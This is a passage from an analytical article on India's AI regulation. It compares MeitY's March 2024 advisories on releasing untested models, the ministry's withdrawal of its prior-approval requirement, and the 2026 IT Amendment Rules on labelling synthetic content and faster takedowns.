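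Sinha also asked why, if permission protected firms, the government was denying it to startups. A startup is less able than Google to survive a large lawsuit, so it would need the protection more. Chandrasekhar nonetheless announced the exemption as good news for startups. Permission could have been useful but too expensive for small firms, but the ministry could then have made applying optional for them.

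The minister's second post contains a better defence. He recommended that every firm releasing an undertested model label it and get users' consent, and he limited the permission requirement to major platforms, so startups would have kept part of the protection. Labels and consent had some legal value, because a user who has agreed to a clear warning will find it harder to claim that the company misled them.

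Permission could have helped a large platform in two ways. If officials had examined the model properly, the company could have cited their approval as evidence that it had taken care. The government would also have found it awkward to prosecute a company for releasing a chatbot that officials had approved. Google might have valued that, since Chandrasekhar had accused it ten days earlier of breaking the criminal code.

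The first benefit depended on an examination, but MeitY had no standards or laboratory for carrying one out. The second was protection against the government. Consumers could still have sued, and Chandrasekhar had said the policy would cover that risk.

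## What the revised advisory changed and what became of the rest

MeitY issued the revised advisory on the evening of Friday 15 March 2024, a day before firms had to report on their compliance with the first one. It dropped the permission and reporting requirements, kept most of the other clauses and widened some of them. A company with a model ready to release no longer had to wait for an official's answer. MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024) understates the change for such a company when it describes the obligations as the same ones in milder language.

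| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Release of untested or unreliable models | Explicit permission and a label | Label only |
| Models covered | "Under-testing / unreliable" | "Under-tested/unreliable", and further development on such models |
| Warning to users | Consent popup suggested | Consent popup or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | The same, plus other laws in force |
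| Bias and elections | Permit no bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Unchanged |
| Synthetic content | Label or metadata identifying the firm's system, or the user and "first originator" | Label or metadata identifying the firm's system, and any user or system that alters the content |
| Notice to users about unlawful material | Required | Unchanged |
| Warning of prosecution | Included | Kept |
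| Compliance report | Within 15 days | None |
| Start | Immediate | Immediate |

### A label instead of permission

Deccan Herald (2024) printed the sentence that replaced the permission requirement. MeitY had removed the demand for approval and changed "must" to "should" and "under-testing" to "under-tested". The last change fixed a fault in the March 1 advisory, because "under-testing" applied to any chatbot that its developer kept testing after release, while "under-tested" applies only to one that the developer has tested too little. MeitY still did not say how much testing was enough, and JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) found the meaning of "unreliable" no clearer than before.

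The clause's vagueness mattered less after the revision. The legal website IPRMENTLAW argued that the clause seemed to cover every AI product. Under the 1 March advisory, that reading would have made every product wait for approval, but the version issued two weeks later required only a warning, and Tripathy thought a minimal disclaimer would be enough.

Even so, lawyers disagreed about what the warning should look like. ChatGPT already displayed a line saying it can make mistakes, and IPRMENTLAW was unsure whether this counted as "equivalent" to a popup. JSA pointed out that companies use consent popups to get users' agreement, while MeitY apparently wanted them only to inform users.

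The phrase "further development on such models" was new and seems to cover companies that adapt someone else's model. A startup that tuned an open model to answer farmers' questions, for example, would have had to label its product. MeitY left Chandrasekhar's startup exemption and all other ministerial clarifications out of the revised text, as AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) notes.

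MeitY addressed both letters to all intermediaries and platforms, so the wording on this point had not changed, although JSA concluded that the ministry had extended the duties from large platforms to all intermediaries. Tripathy advised every intermediary to heed the revised advisory until MeitY formally said otherwise. For a small company, complying was much less of a burden than what its founders had protested against, because it could meet the labelling clause with a line of text.

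### Wider duties on unlawful content and metadata

MeitY now wanted firms to ensure that users could not use AI tools to break "other laws in force" as well as the IT Act. AZB & Partners called this "expansive to say the least". Rule 3(1)(b) already covered much of it, however, because its last item applies to any content that violates any law.

The new wording seems to also cover conduct that involves no posting. If someone asks a chatbot how to hide income from the tax authorities and follows the advice without publishing anything, then on a literal reading the company has let a user break the tax laws with its model. IPRMENTLAW raised the related problem that a user who types an illegal prompt is arguably uploading unlawful content, and the company cannot control what people type.

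Accounts differ on whether the revised metadata clause still covers the first originator of the material. MyInd reported that the phrase "first originator" had been removed, and quoted a new sentence asking firms to configure metadata to identify the "user or computer resource" behind any later change. JSA read the clause as still asking firms to identify the originator, and also whoever altered the material. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan mentioned the originator in its summary of the revised advisory, but only in the March 1 column of its comparison. MyInd's version is more likely to be right, because it reports the wording directly and matches the law firm's comparison.

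The deletion had some legal importance. As Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan explained, the IT Rules let the government order only significant social media intermediaries to identify the first originator of a message. In the March 1 advisory, MeitY had asked for something similar from every intermediary whose software could produce a convincing fake.

The new sentence also created a technical problem. If someone generates a fake speech in one app and trims it in another, the second app has to preserve the original mark and add a record of the edit. MeitY published no standard format for either. AZB & Partners noted that the European Commission considered watermarking immature and easy to remove, so the technology could not ensure that an identifier would be "permanent".

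The December 2023 advisory stayed in effect alongside the new one. JSA wrote that MeitY had replaced the March 1 letter without modifying the December advisory, so the December request for a reminder at every login still applied.

### The eight recipients

MeitY addressed the revised advisory to all intermediaries and platforms but sent it to eight services. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft/LinkedIn and ShareChat, and reports that the same eight had received the December and March 1 letters. Meta owns the first three, so the advisory went to six companies, of which only ShareChat was Indian.

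The list has "for Gemini" beside Google and "for OpenAI" beside Microsoft. Google makes Gemini and could label it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but ChatGPT was a product of OpenAI, which was not on the list. MeitY seems to have looked for AI developers among the social media companies it already dealt with. MyInd noted the underlying problem that AI models are not themselves intermediaries.

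Top Indian News reported that the revised advisory did not apply to Adobe, Ola's Krutrim or Sarvam AI, another Indian developer. The text had no such exception, so it is safer to say that MeitY did not send it to them. Reports conflict on whether Adobe had received the March 1 letter. It had not, according to Business Today's list.

The press reports and law-firm notes on the reversal do not mention any firm that applied for or received permission during the 14 days. This is unsurprising, because MeitY never published an application procedure and Chandrasekhar had exempted startups on the fourth day. Recipients also had until 16 March to report to the ministry, which dropped that requirement before the deadline.

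### Two readings of the reversal

According to Udayavani, MeitY said it issued another advisory because firms were "often negligent" in their due diligence under the IT Rules. That does not explain why the ministry dropped the permission requirement. AZB & Partners presumed that it did so because of objections from industry.

Karthik Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, saw the reversal as a sign of good policymaking. In *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024), he argued that India was putting agility ahead of regulation. In his view, the government trusts companies to balance innovation against risk, deals with problems as they arise and keeps a "hammer" nearby in case it needs one. He expected the revision to encourage OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring untested models to India.

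The speed of the correction supports Nachiappan's view that India's approach is nimble, since few governments abandon a rule within 14 days. His evidence from investment is weaker. He cites the chipmaker Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian groups Reliance and Tata, but Nvidia announced them in September 2023, six months before India introduced the permission requirement.

Apar Gupta, a lawyer and co-founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, thought the revised advisory continued an unlawful practice with one clause removed. "Unlawful" may be too strong for the letter itself, because a ministry can give advice without a statute, though it needs one to punish firms that ignore the advice. Lawyers disagreed about whether MeitY meant to do that. AZB & Partners considered the revised advisory non-binding and said Vaishnaw had confirmed this, but the statement it cites dates from 4 March, so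 it concerned the earlier letter. In *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*, Saraf and Partners doubted that the revised advisory was enforceable by itself, but thought its language and officials' later comments suggested that they expected firms to comply.

Gupta's reading fits the rest of the text better. In early March, critics had pointed out several other defects, including undefined terms and a lack of legal authority. A nimble ministry could have fixed these in the same two weeks, but MeitY removed the clause that had caused the outrage and left the rest unchanged.

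### Prior approval and the 2025 guidelines

MeitY did not return to the idea of approving models before release. In November 2025 it published the India AI Governance Guidelines, a policy document without legal force. The guidelines state that India does not need a separate AI law for now and can manage the risks through existing laws, targeted amendments and voluntary measures. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and they do not propose requiring a licence to release a model.

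This was close to Vaishnaw's position in April 2023. Even without an AI law, the ministry could add new obligations to the IT Rules, and it did so three months after the guidelines.

### How labelling became a rule

MeitY had considered amending the rules before the Gemini dispute. AZB & Partners cites a January 2024 press report in which the ministry indicated that it might amend Rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models if the Digital India Act took too long, which it did. MeitY published draft amendments on "synthetically generated information" in 2025 and notified the final version on 10 February 2026. The new rules took effect on 20 February, a schedule that Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) called an "aggressive timeline".

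The ministry had a much stronger legal basis for the 2026 amendments than for the advisories. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* traces the amendments to the government's rule-making power in section 87 of the IT Act, which MeitY had not used for either advisory. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour without any argument over whether an official's letter created the duty.

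Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas summarises the definition of synthetic information as audio, visual or audio-visual material artificially created or altered so that it appears real. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) lists exceptions for routine good-faith edits, accessibility improvements and some educational uses. Someone can therefore brighten a holiday photograph without labelling it, but would probably need to add a label if they replaced a face in it.

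Both advisories had also covered text, which this definition leaves out. The 2026 rules therefore don't require a synthetic-content label on a chatbot's written answer, even if it is wrong or biased, and would not have required one on Gemini's reply about Modi.

For pictures and sound, the duties are more exact than anything in the advisories:

| Subject | Advisories of 2024 | Rules from 20 February 2026 |
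|---|---|---|
| Label on images and video | A label or metadata, in no set form | Prominent, easily noticeable and adequately perceivable |
| Label on audio | A label or metadata, in no set form | A spoken or other audio disclosure at the start |
| Metadata | Permanent and unique, if the firm chose it over a label | Permanent metadata or a unique identifier, where possible |
| Effect of a breach | Disputed | Possible loss of safe harbour |

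MeitY's 2025 draft would have required the label to fill at least 10 per cent of the visible area. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* reports that the ministry dropped the figure and used the word "prominent" instead. Designers gained some freedom, but they now have to guess how small a label can be before an official decides that it is not prominent.

According to Mondaq, the rules require labels on "permitted" synthetic material and set apart certain other kinds that a label does not make acceptable, including material that falsely depicts a person or a real event. A company can therefore release a video generator in India without asking the government, but it has to label the clips and try to stop users from making deceptive ones.

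MeitY also made platforms act faster. They have three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful material after a valid court or government order, a change that Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) also reports. For complaints about intimate images, nudity or impersonation, Singh gives a limit of two hours. The shopkeeper in the earlier example, whose face appears in a fake confession, could have expected action within 24 hours in 2024. (Singh's article, from August 2026, presents some of these limits as proposals, although they had been in force since February.)

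Platforms must also remind users of the rules every three months, up from once a year. In December 2023, MeitY had requested a reminder at every login.

Singh warns that platforms will have too little time for human review and may let software remove parody, satire and political commentary. He also expects small platforms to struggle with the cost of moderation, detection tools and permanent identifiers. Startups made a similar complaint in March 2024, but it has more substance now because a three-hour limit requires staff or software at all hours, whereas a small firm could satisfy the revised advisory's labelling clause with a disclaimer.

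### Whether the revised advisory still applies

MeitY does not appear to have withdrawn the revised advisory. The tracking site Digital Policy Alert lists it as adopted and records no later event in *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Guidelines on due diligence by intermediaries*. This suggests that no later advisory has replaced it, but is only weak evidence that anyone still enforces it.

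The 2026 rules have superseded the advisory's clause on synthetic pictures and sound. Its clauses on bias, warnings about unreliable models and labelling generated text appear to have no equivalent in those rules, so they still depend on the advisory. A company that ignored them would be in much the same legal position as in 2024, unless MeitY brings into force its proposed Rule 3(4), which would make advisories binding. Even then, the ministry would probably have to reissue the advisory, because the draft rule requires an advisory to state its legal basis and JSA found the basis of this one ambiguous.

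In November 2026 an official told Business Standard that the government was likely to propose a way for people to ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and non-consensual images of themselves. The official said most such removals required a police complaint or court order. Yet the IT Rules already let the person shown in a morphed image complain directly to the platform.
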